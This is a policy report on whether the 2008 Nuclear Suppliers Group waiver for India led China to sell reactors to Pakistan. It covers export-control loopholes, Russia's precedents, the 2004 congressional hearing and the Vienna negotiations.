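# China's reactor sales to Pakistan after the US–India nuclear deal, and whether one power's exemption leads a rival to match it

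## Nuclear export rules and their exceptions

Since the early 1990s China has agreed to build seven nuclear power reactors in Pakistan. Six are running and the seventh is under construction. Pakistan signed for five of the seven after September 2008, when the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting governments, to grant a formal waiver letting its members sell nuclear goods to India, Pakistan's neighbour and rival. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the group's rules would ordinarily bar reactor sales to either. China never asked for a waiver for Pakistan and said that an older agreement covered its sales. Pakistan claimed the same access to nuclear trade as India, which this report calls the parity argument.

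Did the US exemption for India lead China to make one for Pakistan? An exemption here is any way for a supplier to serve a partner that the general rule would exclude. A counter-exemption is one that a power gives its partner because a rival has given one to its own. A patron is a state that supplies a partner with strategic technology and shields it from restrictions. If exemptions do lead to counter-exemptions, people who write export rules for newer technologies, such as AI chips, need to plan for them. If China would have sold the reactors anyway, the nuclear case gives them less reason to worry than it appears to. To judge which is true, readers need to know something about what the rules require and how a government can get around them.

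### The treaty and the suppliers' group

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India first exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so export controls treat both as non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons.

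Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment made for processing or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting. Read plainly, the article covers the material involved in the deal, such as the fuel that passes through the reactor being sold. It does not require the buyer to accept inspection of all its other nuclear plants, although the phrase "the safeguards required by this Article" leaves some room for a stricter reading. The suppliers later adopted this wider requirement outside the treaty.

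The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven governments met in London in 1975 to agree on common terms of sale, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. It now has 48 participating governments. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it decides by consensus, and its guidelines are political commitments rather than law. Each government applies them through its national legislation and alone decides on its export licences. On its website, the group describes itself as a voluntary association not created by treaty. It has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork.

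The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, which makes its rules as hard to tighten as to loosen. In May 2004 the Bush administration wanted the group to refuse all nuclear exports to countries that had not accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers. The proposal failed after Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted such protocols, voiced reservations and Russia sought to limit the condition to the most sensitive exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*. The group admitted China at the same meeting. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, admission also requires consensus and new members must accept the guidelines in full, so China took on the same guidelines as the existing members.

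The 2000 edition of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000), sets out no penalty for a supplier that makes a prohibited sale. Its procedure for violations is aimed at buyers. If a recipient explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards, the suppliers consult and may agree to cut off trade with it. Because the group acts by consensus, an accused supplier could presumably block any collective finding against itself.

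### The condition of 1992

The early guidelines called for safeguards only on the goods sold, so a buyer could run an inspected imported reactor and a secret home-built one at the same time. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference recommended that suppliers ask for full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. Suppliers adopted this policy in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 in a declaration, the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), and its substance has been in paragraph 4 of the guidelines ever since.

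The guidelines are IAEA document INFCIRC/254, Part 1. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces a revision of them on behalf of the participating governments, including China. Paragraph 4(a) of that revision lets suppliers sell to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the buyer "has brought into force an agreement with the IAEA" that places under safeguards "all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities". Source material is chiefly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The rule applies to goods on the group's trigger list, which covers reactors, fuel and equipment made specially for nuclear use.

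Full-scope safeguards are inspections of all the nuclear material and facilities in a country. The model for full-scope agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which covers all peaceful nuclear activity on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Item-specific safeguards are older and cover only named facilities or materials. The IAEA drew up the rules for them in 1965, before the NPT existed, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version.

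Pakistan illustrates the difference between item-specific and full-scope safeguards. The IAEA inspects a Chinese-built power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, where inspectors can compare the fuel that went in with the fuel that came out and report if any is missing. It does not inspect Khushab, also in Punjab, where Pakistan runs heavy-water reactors that make plutonium for its weapons. Item-specific safeguards allow this because they cover only Chashma. Full-scope safeguards would require Pakistan to declare Khushab as well, which would mean giving up the weapons programme that Khushab serves. The 1992 requirement for full-scope safeguards therefore amounted to a ban on new reactor imports for Pakistan, and for India before 2008, as long as they kept their nuclear weapons.

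One argument for such a ban is fairness to the countries that gave up weapons and accepted inspectors at all their nuclear sites. Another is that imported fuel and training for an inspected reactor can free domestically mined uranium and locally trained engineers for an uninspected one. How much this matters depends on whether a shortage of uranium or skilled staff limits the military programme, which will differ from country to country. An argument against the ban is that refusing to build at Chashma would not have brought inspectors into Khushab.

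The parties to the NPT, including China, also endorsed the condition at their 1995 conference. They applied it only to new supply arrangements and exempted existing ones, as the suppliers had done in Warsaw.

### Four routes round the condition

Paragraph 4(c), the grandfather clause, lifts the condition from "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992". For countries that joined later, the condition "only applies to agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence", which for China is 2004. The supplier decides for itself whether a sale qualifies. It needs an agreement drawn up by the cut-off date, but the paragraph does not require it to publish the agreement, register it with the group on joining, or say how many reactors it covers.

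The paragraph also does not define "agreement". If only a contract for a particular reactor counts, the clause expires once the supplier has finished that reactor, but if a general promise of nuclear cooperation counts, the clause could cover plants that nobody had designed when the two governments signed. The Warsaw statement is no clearer, since it refers only to existing agreements and contracts. Paragraph 4(d) of the guidelines requires goods sold under an old agreement to have their own IAEA safeguards, so a grandfathered reactor is still subject to inspection. The guidelines also commit suppliers to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full condition under such agreements, but set no deadline.

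Chashma-2 is the simple case. China and Pakistan made the deal on 4 May 2004, before China became a full member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 10 June, and the group's rules exempt deals made before a country joined. The Arms Control Association correctly described the sale as contrary to the group's principles but allowed by its rules. China has since relied on the same exemption for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, where the claim is much harder to check.

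Under the safety exception, a supplier may also serve a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when it deems the goods "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. It should inform the other governments and, "if appropriate", consult them, but it does not need their consent. It must be able to identify an existing plant and a danger that the delivery would reduce. A replacement valve or a control system easily qualifies. Fuel is more doubtful, because a reactor that stops for lack of fuel is not obviously unsafe. A whole new reactor does not qualify, because it is not an existing facility.

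The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no paragraph on waivers and set no tests for a candidate to pass. But the 2000 text allows any change with unanimous consent, and governments that can rewrite a rule together can also agree to lift it for one country, as they did for India in 2008. Any participating government can block a waiver, so the applicant's sponsor must satisfy the most reluctant of them. In practice, this is likely to require promises from the applicant and a lot of diplomatic pressure from the sponsor. A waiver takes more effort than the other routes but gives the applicant more in return. It is public, does not expire with an old contract, and opens the market to every supplier in the group, including the sponsor's competitors.

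Finally, a government can openly disregard the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and license the sale without justifying it to anyone, since the licensing decision is its own. If it is a party to the NPT, it must still ensure that the material comes under safeguards, because Article III.2 is legally binding. A supplier that sells Pakistan a reactor under safeguards can therefore argue that it complies with the treaty even while ignoring the group. The consequences are political: complaints from other members, perhaps sanctions by one of them under its own law, and some loss of credibility the next time the supplier wants the group to hold a third country to the rules.

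Breaking the rules differs on paper from using the grandfather clause, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which a government is doing. A supplier that says an unpublished agreement covers a sale may be telling the truth, stretching a vague document, or using the agreement as an excuse for a breach, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no court or secretariat to find out. A patron that can invoke an old agreement on its own authority also has little reason to request a waiver that any of 47 other governments could refuse, so the absence of a request is weak evidence of its motives for selling.

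### The reactors that China has built in Pakistan

Pakistan has two nuclear power stations, one at Chashma and one on the coast at Karachi. Karachi's first reactor was Canadian and closed in 2021. All the later reactors at both stations are Chinese designs. The first four at Chashma are small, at about 300 megawatts each, and the other three are Hualong Ones, China's standard large export model.

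| Reactor | Gross capacity (megawatts) | Agreement | Start of construction | Start of operation (first power to the grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 325 | by 1992 | August 1993 | June 2000 |
| Chashma-2 | 325 | May 2004 | December 2005 | March 2011 |
| Chashma-3 | 340 | April 2009 | May 2011 | October 2016 |
| Chashma-4 | 340 | April 2009 | December 2011 | June 2017 |
| Karachi-2 | 1,100 | 2013 | August 2015 | March 2021 |
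| Karachi-3 | 1,100 | 2013 | May 2016 | March 2022 |
| Chashma-5 | 1,200 | November 2017 | December 2024 | under construction |

The agreement dates are the least certain in the table, because governments tend to announce a reactor several times and the date depends on which document is used. For Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, the table uses the engineering and design contract. For Chashma-5, it uses the 2017 agreement, although the two sides had agreed in principle on a fifth unit in March 2013 and did not hold a groundbreaking ceremony until July 2023. A difference of a year matters little for most purposes, but it matters for the grandfather clause. Chashma-2 is the last reactor in the table whose contract predates China's membership of the group, so any claim that the clause covers Chashma-3 or later reactors has to rely on some earlier document.

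## Supply under old contracts before the India deal: Russia in India, China in Pakistan

George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh announced the US–India nuclear deal in July 2005. By then Russia was building two reactors in India, and China had finished one in Pakistan and signed for another. Both countries agreed to these sales before Washington offered India an exemption, so the sales cannot have been responses to one. They also show how far each supplier would stretch an old agreement, and China's defence of its later sales depends on stretching one.

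### Two reactors at Kudankulam

The Soviet Union first offered India a 1,000-megawatt power reactor in 1979. The talks lasted nine years, partly because India refused to let inspectors into all of its nuclear plants. The Soviet Union eventually settled for item-specific safeguards, and in September 1988 the IAEA's board approved an agreement that covered only the reactors and their Soviet fuel. On 20 November, Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi signed a deal for two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, on India's southern coast. The deal broke no rule of the suppliers' group, which did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992.

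Moody (1997), in *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal*, described how the project then nearly ended. Preliminary work stopped by January 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up. In March Boris Yeltsin signed a decree that made full-scope safeguards a condition of Russian nuclear sales, and in April Russia joined the other suppliers in adopting the same condition. In October P. K. Iyengar, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, said the deal had completely collapsed because Russia had no capital for it, but neither side formally cancelled it.

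Russia returned to the project a few years later and changed its position on safeguards. In January 1995, when other members of the group asked about reports of a new contract, a Russian official answered that the sale would go ahead only if India complied with full-scope safeguards, which India would not accept. In May 1996 a Russian government resolution exempted all nuclear contracts signed before 1992 from this condition. Money seems to explain the change better than strategy. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, wanted to raise his ministry's exports from about $2 billion in 1995 to $3.5 billion a year by 2000, and said Russia would repay its debts with the earnings.

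The United States accused Russia of violating the guidelines. Russia replied that the 1988 agreement predated the condition. It had a good case on the number and location of the reactors, since it went on to build the two units that Gorbachev and Gandhi had agreed on. Its claim that this was still the same deal is weaker. In October 1989 the two sides had not yet signed a contract for the design study, let alone for the plant, and in 1991 they were still arguing about design and finance. Under the original agreement a Soviet company would deliver finished plants, but by 1997 India expected to build them itself with Russian equipment, and the Russian ministry conceded that the technology was newer than what the Soviet Union had promised. World Nuclear News' *Russia and India agree on more Kudankulam reactors* traces the construction to an agreement of June 1998, a month after India's nuclear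 tests. Moody thought the sale might fit the language of the guidelines but strained their intent, which seems fair.

Russia took a generous view of what keeps an old agreement in force, and still called the sale the 1988 deal after financing fell through, the terms changed and years passed. But that deal covered only two reactors. Russia's treatment of the next four units at the same site is the closest comparison with what China later did at Chashma.

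Vladimir Putin visited India in January 2007 and signed an agreement in principle for four more reactors at Kudankulam. If Russia had believed that the 1988 agreement covered the whole site, it could have gone straight to contracts and called the new units an extension, but it did not. Singh announced in February 2008 that the negotiations were complete, but World Nuclear News reported at the time that the two governments could not finalise the deal because of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's restrictions. The group granted India its waiver on 6 September 2008, and France and the United States signed their own agreements with India over the following weeks. Russia and India then signed a new intergovernmental agreement on 5 December, according to *India And Russia Confirm Plans For Additional Kudankulam Units* (Dalton, 2008). The Arms Control Association said this agreement cemented the 2007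 memorandum. Nuclear Engineering International's *India and Russia strengthen nuclear cooperation* also traces the six-reactor plant to two agreements, from 1988 and 2008.

Russia waited for the waiver, but it is less clear whether it did so because of the limits of the grandfather clause. By January 2007 the United States had been lobbying the group on India's behalf for most of a year, so Russia lost little by waiting, and a rushed contract might have annoyed governments whose consent India needed. China had no prospect of a waiver for Pakistan when it wanted to sell more reactors. Perhaps Russia would also have stretched the 1988 agreement if it had seen no better option. Still, Russia had used the clause before and had strong commercial reasons to use it again, yet it treated the 1988 agreement as covering only two reactors.

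### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia also sold India fuel for two small American-built reactors at the Tarapur station in Maharashtra. The United States had supplied their fuel until 1980 and France then took over, so Russia presumably had no old contract to cite. It relied instead on the safety exception.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, Russia and India reportedly made the fuel deal in August 2000. At a Nuclear Suppliers Group meeting that December, an "overwhelming majority" of the 39 members told Russia that the shipment would be inconsistent with its commitments. Russia shipped the fuel anyway in February 2001. In *Russian Shipment of Low Enriched Uranium Fuel to India*, the State Department's deputy spokesman, Reeker (2001), called the delivery a violation and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement. Pakistan also objected, fearing that India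 might put the fuel to military use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Complaints over Russian fuel shipments*. Russia answered that the reactors needed the fuel to operate safely.

In March 2006 Russia again supplied fuel for the two reactors at Tarapur. The Indian foreign ministry's spokesman, Navtej Sarna, described the delivery as "a limited amount of uranium fuel" and, according to Dawn, said it would let the plant operate safely and provide much-needed electricity to the western power grid. His mention of electricity weakens the safety justification, because the exception in the NSG guidelines covers danger, not power shortages. Officials quoted in Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) said that Tarapur needed the fuel urgently to avoid shutting down.

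At a briefing published by the Embassy of India, a reporter asked whether Russia could do this alone or needed the group's clearance. The official replied that Russia had notified the group, citing the clause, and he said this answered the question. He was right that Russia did not need the group's consent.

Washington had reservations about the 2006 delivery too, but was in a poor position to press them. RFE/RL (2006) noted that news of the delivery came out in the same month that Bush and Singh agreed on the next stage of the US–India nuclear deal. By then the United States was circulating a draft decision that would have let every member of the group sell fuel to India's safeguarded reactors.

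The 2001 delivery is the more revealing one for the years before the India deal. Nearly the whole group told Russia in advance that it was wrong, but Russia went ahead and remained a member. Any government thinking of joining could see that the exceptions gave a determined supplier considerable freedom.

### China joins the other club first

China agreed to supply Chashma-1 in 1991, according to NTI. It was then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had not yet joined the NPT. In 1995 the United States asked China to join either of the two bodies that coordinate nuclear export controls, the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Zangger Committee. In the Zangger Committee, exporting countries agree on what the NPT's export article requires. The treaty requires safeguards only on the goods supplied, so the committee does too.

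China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, later gave what he called "an obvious reason" in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf 2004). China was supplying Pakistan's Chashma plant, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have required full-scope safeguards, which Pakistan did not accept. Wolf was an American official describing Chinese motives, but the dates support his explanation, because China was still building Chashma-1 at the time. China was already choosing its memberships so that it could keep supplying Pakistan eight years before the India deal.

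The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet require full-scope safeguards when the Soviet Union signed for Kudankulam in 1988 or when China agreed on Chashma-1 three years later, so the Soviet deal was not an exemption that China could have matched. Wolf, who examined China's decisions in some detail, explained them by its supply to Pakistan and mentioned India only to explain Russia's behaviour.

China moved slowly towards joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By the group's plenary in May 2002, it had expressed interest in how members handled existing contracts, and in autumn 2003 Chinese officials in Vienna asked American diplomats how the grandfather clause worked. Wolf took the questions as "a sure sign of serious intent" to join. They are equally consistent with China working out how much of its trade with Pakistan it could keep after joining, and probably both explanations are true.

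China applied on 26 January 2004, promising to follow the guidelines once admitted and to write full-scope safeguards into its export law. On 4 May, while the application was pending, it signed the agreement to supply Chashma-2, just in time for the grandfather clause to cover the reactor. Wolf told Congress that Washington had known for some time that China planned to supply it, so China probably did not invent the project to beat the deadline.

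Before China joined, some members tried to tighten the wording it was about to rely on. The group's consultative committee met in Vienna on 23 and 24 March 2004 and discussed a compromise text to clarify both the grandfather clause and the safety exception. One delegation blocked it, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004), which does not name the country. It cannot have been China, which had no vote yet. Russia is the most likely candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. It had relied on both exceptions to supply India, and Wolf told Congress two months later that Russia had caused difficulties in the group, probably in part to protect its nuclear trade with India. The attempt had failed before the May plenary, and China entered under a clause that still did not define an agreement.

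### The House hearing of 18 May 2004

Six days before the plenary opened, the House Committee on International Relations questioned Wolf about China's application. The transcript, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), shows that members raised most of the problems that later occurred in under an hour of questioning.

Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, was inclined to support China's entry and accepted that the grandfather clause would cover the Chashma-2 contract. But he warned that, months or years later, China might justify more cooperation with Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He therefore wanted the scope of the Pakistan contract in writing before China got in, in "specific and exclusive detail". An exclusive list, unlike a list of what China intends to supply, would have ruled out anything not on it.

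Wolf said that the United States would prefer no country to give Pakistan peaceful nuclear cooperation. But he said that Chashma-2 would be under IAEA safeguards and that the group had always let new members complete existing contracts. His written statement added that China had promised to give the group details of the Chashma-2 supply, which the guidelines did not require. He also predicted that China would not cause the sort of trouble over supply relationships that Russia had caused over India, because "this is not an issue for China". This prediction was surprising because China had stayed out of the group for years over its supply to Pakistan.

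Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, then asked several times whether China would break the rules if it made the same deal after joining. Wolf finally answered, "No. No. The contract will be grandfathered." Taken literally, this is wrong, because the condition applies to agreements made after a country joins. Wolf was almost certainly still talking about the contract of 4 May. As a result, though, the administration's only witness never told the committee plainly that a third reactor would be against the rules.

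At the end, Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract that was supposed to exempt Chashma-2. Wolf had not. He said Washington had told China that it expected prompt information on any continuing support for foreign civil nuclear programmes that China wished to exempt, including Chashma-2 and "any other support activities". He was not aware of a reply, but the conversations had begun only a couple of weeks before.

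Ackerman asked whether anyone had requested the contract. Wolf was not aware that anyone had. He said the contract might be commercially sensitive and doubted that Westinghouse would show one of its contracts to a third party. Ackerman replied that Westinghouse might, if that were required to join something it wanted to join. "Well, maybe we did not think about asking for the contract," Wolf said. Ackerman suggested that he ask, because perhaps the clause did not cover the reactor. The hearing ended after Wolf promised to look at the idea and seek details of the contract.

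The group admits members by consensus, so the United States could have held up China's entry until it saw the papers, which makes Ackerman's position appealing in hindsight. But Wolf's position was more reasonable than it sounded. Outside the group, China could sell Pakistan as many safeguarded reactors as it liked without breaking any commitment to the suppliers. Wolf argued that making entry conditional on other demands would achieve nothing on those issues and might end cooperation on the nuclear ones. He also said Ackerman was overestimating America's ability to stop the sale.

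But Lantos's request would not have stopped Chashma-2, only the reactors that China was not admitting to. There was also a rough precedent in Iran. When the committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, asked about Iran, Wolf said that an earlier understanding with China had exempted two existing projects there, that these were winding down slowly, and that he saw no clear sign of other continuing Chinese work. China seems to have kept to the exempted projects, at least as far as Wolf could tell in open session.

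### What China told the group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China at its plenary later that month. China told the members something about its trade with Pakistan, but neither China nor the group has ever published the statement. Outsiders know about it only from a few people and governments, whose accounts do not all agree.

China almost certainly made a statement about its existing supply contracts with Pakistan when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. *Condoleezza Rice and Germany on the Sino-Pakistan Deal* (Hibbs 2011) reports that the German government told members of parliament in 2011 that China had made such a statement and that the group's members had agreed to keep it confidential. Germany was a member in 2004 and had no obvious reason to invent this. When it gave this answer, it was also accepting China's defence of its later sales, so it was not trying to make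 China look bad.

The best account of the contents comes from Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state. In April 2006 Senator Richard Lugar asked her in writing whether the India deal might lead China to seek more reactor exports to Pakistan. Her reply is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006). China, she wrote, had disclosed in 2004 that it intended to continue some cooperation under the grandfather clause. This would include:

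- lifetime support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2
- heavy water and safety services for the old Canadian-built reactor at Karachi
- fuel and safety services for two research reactors at PINSTECH, Pakistan's nuclear research institute

No further power reactor is on the list. Rice added that China would need the group's agreement to supply one. She said she did not expect the members to agree and that the United States would not support it.

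This is strong evidence, with two weaknesses. First, Rice was trying to win Congress over to the India deal, so it suited her to say that China had no such plans and could not act on them anyway. That motive casts more doubt on her forecast than on her list, which is detailed down to heavy water for a particular reactor and reads like a summary of a document. Dozens of other governments had heard the original and could have contradicted her. The list also looks like the information that Wolf told the House his government had requested. Second, Rice wrote that the cooperation "would include" these items, which does not mean that China had ruled out all others. Nothing in her answer shows that Washington ever got the exclusive list that Lantos wanted.

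Hibbs went further in an earlier article, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011). He wrote that people who were present in 2004 had told him China listed its commitments and also said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. Hibbs specializes in this trade, and there is no reason to doubt that people told him this, but he did not name them. If they were American officials, their story and Rice's are really one source. Also, "no intention" describes a plan, which a government can change. NTI reports that China told the group it "would not supply any further reactors", which sounds much more like a promise, but NTI does not say who heard it.

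A later American account is vaguer than Rice's. Thomas Countryman, who held Wolf's old post, said in 2015 that members had agreed in 2004 "to grandfather construction of plants in Pakistan which China had initiated". Rediff (2016) quotes the remark from a Congressional Research Service report. The past tense suggests Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. But in 2004 Chashma-1 was already running and China had not started building Chashma-2, so "initiated" must have meant something broader than starting construction. China could have used that ambiguity to argue that other plants were covered.

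China very probably gave the group a list in 2004, and the list very probably stopped at Chashma-2, but whether China also promised to stop there is uncertain. Even without such a promise, the list is a problem for China, which said in 2010 that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. If it did, China appears to have left out two power reactors when it told the other members what it meant to go on supplying, even though it mentioned the heavy water.

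## The 2008 waiver for India

In July 2005 George W. Bush promised Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". American law barred nuclear trade with countries that kept some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines barred it for other suppliers too. Bush therefore needed votes in Congress and the consent of the group's 44 other member governments.

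The administration argued that three decades of refusing to trade had not persuaded India to give up its weapons, and that India was a rising democracy with great energy needs. The Congressional Research Service (2005) also mentioned the idea of building up ties with India to "counterbalance" China. This motive gave China a reason, unrelated to nuclear safeguards, to dislike the deal.

### From the joint statement to the vote in Congress

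Bush visited Delhi in March 2006 and accepted India's plan to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards. Robert Einhorn, a specialist at a Washington think tank, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that six of the 14 were imported and had to be under safeguards anyway (*The U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Deal*, 2006). He judged the plan by how much bomb material India could make in the other plants, and thought the percentage under safeguards meant nothing. He estimated that two or three large reactors could yield enough plutonium for well over 50 weapons a year.

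American negotiators first asked India to stop producing material for weapons. When India refused, they asked it to put most of its facilities under safeguards, including its fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. India refused again. Einhorn blamed the administration's haste, since Bush did not want to come home from a failed summit. The plan left India entirely free to decide whether its future power reactors would be civilian, but Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, expected India to make them all civilian, which would eventually bring about 90 percent of its facilities under safeguards.

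In December 2006 Bush signed the Hyde Act, which opened the way for an agreement with India despite its uninspected plants. The act required American nuclear trade to stop if India tested a weapon, unless the president intervened. The two governments finished negotiating the agreement in July 2007. India then needed a safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008. According to the published text, India would place its civilian facilities under safeguards "so as to facilitate full civil nuclear cooperation". India chose those facilities, so the inspections remained item-specific in substance, though they covered far more plants than before.

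The Nuclear Suppliers Group then granted India the waiver on 6 September. Congress skipped most of its usual procedure and approved the US–India agreement within four weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

### What the decision allows

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows but does not require member governments to sell India reactors, fuel and other trigger-list goods, as well as dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. All of these goods must be for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. The waiver sets aside the requirement for full-scope safeguards and has no expiry date or limit on the number of reactors.

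The decision keeps the ordinary guidelines for enrichment and reprocessing, which are more sensitive because the same technologies make reactor fuel and bomb material. Under those guidelines, suppliers should "exercise restraint", but sales are not forbidden. The decision does not specify what happens if India tests another nuclear weapon. If a member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the governments meet and follow the existing procedure for buyers that break the rules. That procedure requires consensus, so one government friendly to India could prevent a collective cut-off, although any supplier could still stop its own sales.

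India pledged to separate its civilian facilities in phases and place them under safeguards, to sign an additional protocol for them, and to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lack it. It also promised to control exports effectively in line with the group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and support a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Three years of negotiation had added little to the promises that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) listed when Bush and Singh announced the deal. Einhorn had told the Senate that several of them merely restated what India was already doing.

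### How Washington won over the holdouts

The suppliers first discussed an American draft in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008. Britain, France, Russia and Spain strongly supported the deal, according to Dawn. France and Russia had reactors to sell. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland worked together to change the draft, and Japan was sceptical too.

The six did not oppose an exemption in principle. In their opening statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published in full in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*, they accepted that India had a unique need for energy and said that their amendments used concepts already found in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws and existing supply agreements. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, they wanted to end trade if India conducted another nuclear test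 and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The Hyde Act already imposed many of these conditions on American exporters, and Kimball (2008), who ran the Arms Control Association, complained that the Bush administration was resisting them in Vienna. The resistance was commercially odd, since a looser waiver would leave French and Russian companies freer than American ones to sell to India. It makes more sense as a concession to India, whose government had demanded a "clean" exemption and risked its survival on the deal.

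The August meeting ended without a decision, and Washington circulated a revised draft. Arms Control Wonk's *NSG Exemption (Take 2)* (2008) compared it with the old one word for word and found the two fairly similar, apart from new text on consultation and exchange of information. The group met again on 4 September, and by Srivastava's count seven governments were still holding out at the end of the first day.

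On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement that reaffirmed the "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". Lewis (2008, *India Gets NSG Waiver*) called it little more than boilerplate, but a European diplomat told Varadarajan (2008, *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*) that it was the turning point. India would not let the group make the statement part of the decision, so they compromised on a clause that based the waiver on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". The Netherlands and Norway then dropped their opposition, and Switzerland followed early on 6 September.

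The holdouts also received assurances that were not written into the decision. Members said during the consultations that none of them currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. The Washington Post, as cited in Rediff's *Behind-the-scene truth of NSG waiver* (2008), described a private understanding not to make such sales in the "foreseeable future". The Arms Control Association adds that many governments expected the group to soon adopt general criteria restricting these exports to parties to the NPT, which would exclude India without naming it. That expectation was optimistic, because the talks on those criteria had lasted four years and were at a stalemate, as Squassoni (2008) had pointed out weeks earlier in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

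The United States and India overcame the remaining objections through pressure. Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone throughout the meeting, and one diplomat told Varadarajan that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Overnight, American and Indian officials pressed the remaining governments one at a time. An Indian official explained that the holdouts were a problem as a group, but none wanted to be the last one objecting. Austria and Ireland gave way, followed by New Zealand. A diplomat told Reuters that the decision was met with "complete silence".

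New Zealand then declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These statements explain how the three governments would read the waiver, but they do not bind France or Russia. Lewis worried that India thought it had protection against some of the consequences of another test, while many suppliers thought India had promised not to test.

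### What China did in Vienna

China could have blocked the waiver at any point. In March 2006 its foreign ministry had said that exceptions should not weaken international safeguards. By August 2007 its tone was milder. An official from the ministry's nuclear division, reading from prepared notes, told American diplomats that China supported such cooperation "in principle", according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China Shows Interest in Details of 123 Agreement* (2007). He asked what would happen if India tested again and whether the agreement covered enrichment technology. The embassy's report does not mention Pakistan.

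Three days before the September meeting, a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the deal a "major blow" to nonproliferation (Buckley, *China state paper lashes India-U.S. nuclear deal*). When American diplomats asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether its policy had changed, an official replied that the commentary was the writer's private view and that China hoped for a "balanced approach". *MFA Says No Change in China's Position* (U.S. Embassy Beijing, 2008) described China's position as "calculated ambiguity".

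*Inscrutable Chinese Behaviour at NSG Meet in Vienna* (Varadarajan 2008) gives the fullest account of what China did at the meeting. It draws on interviews with unnamed diplomats, who disagreed about China's motives but agreed on much of the sequence of events. China quietly supported the six governments' proposals. On 5 September it began offering many small amendments of its own, including language that might have let "other states" seek a similar waiver. Varadarajan took "other states" to mean Pakistan. Almost every member, including the six, rejected the idea, and one diplomat called it a complete non-starter.

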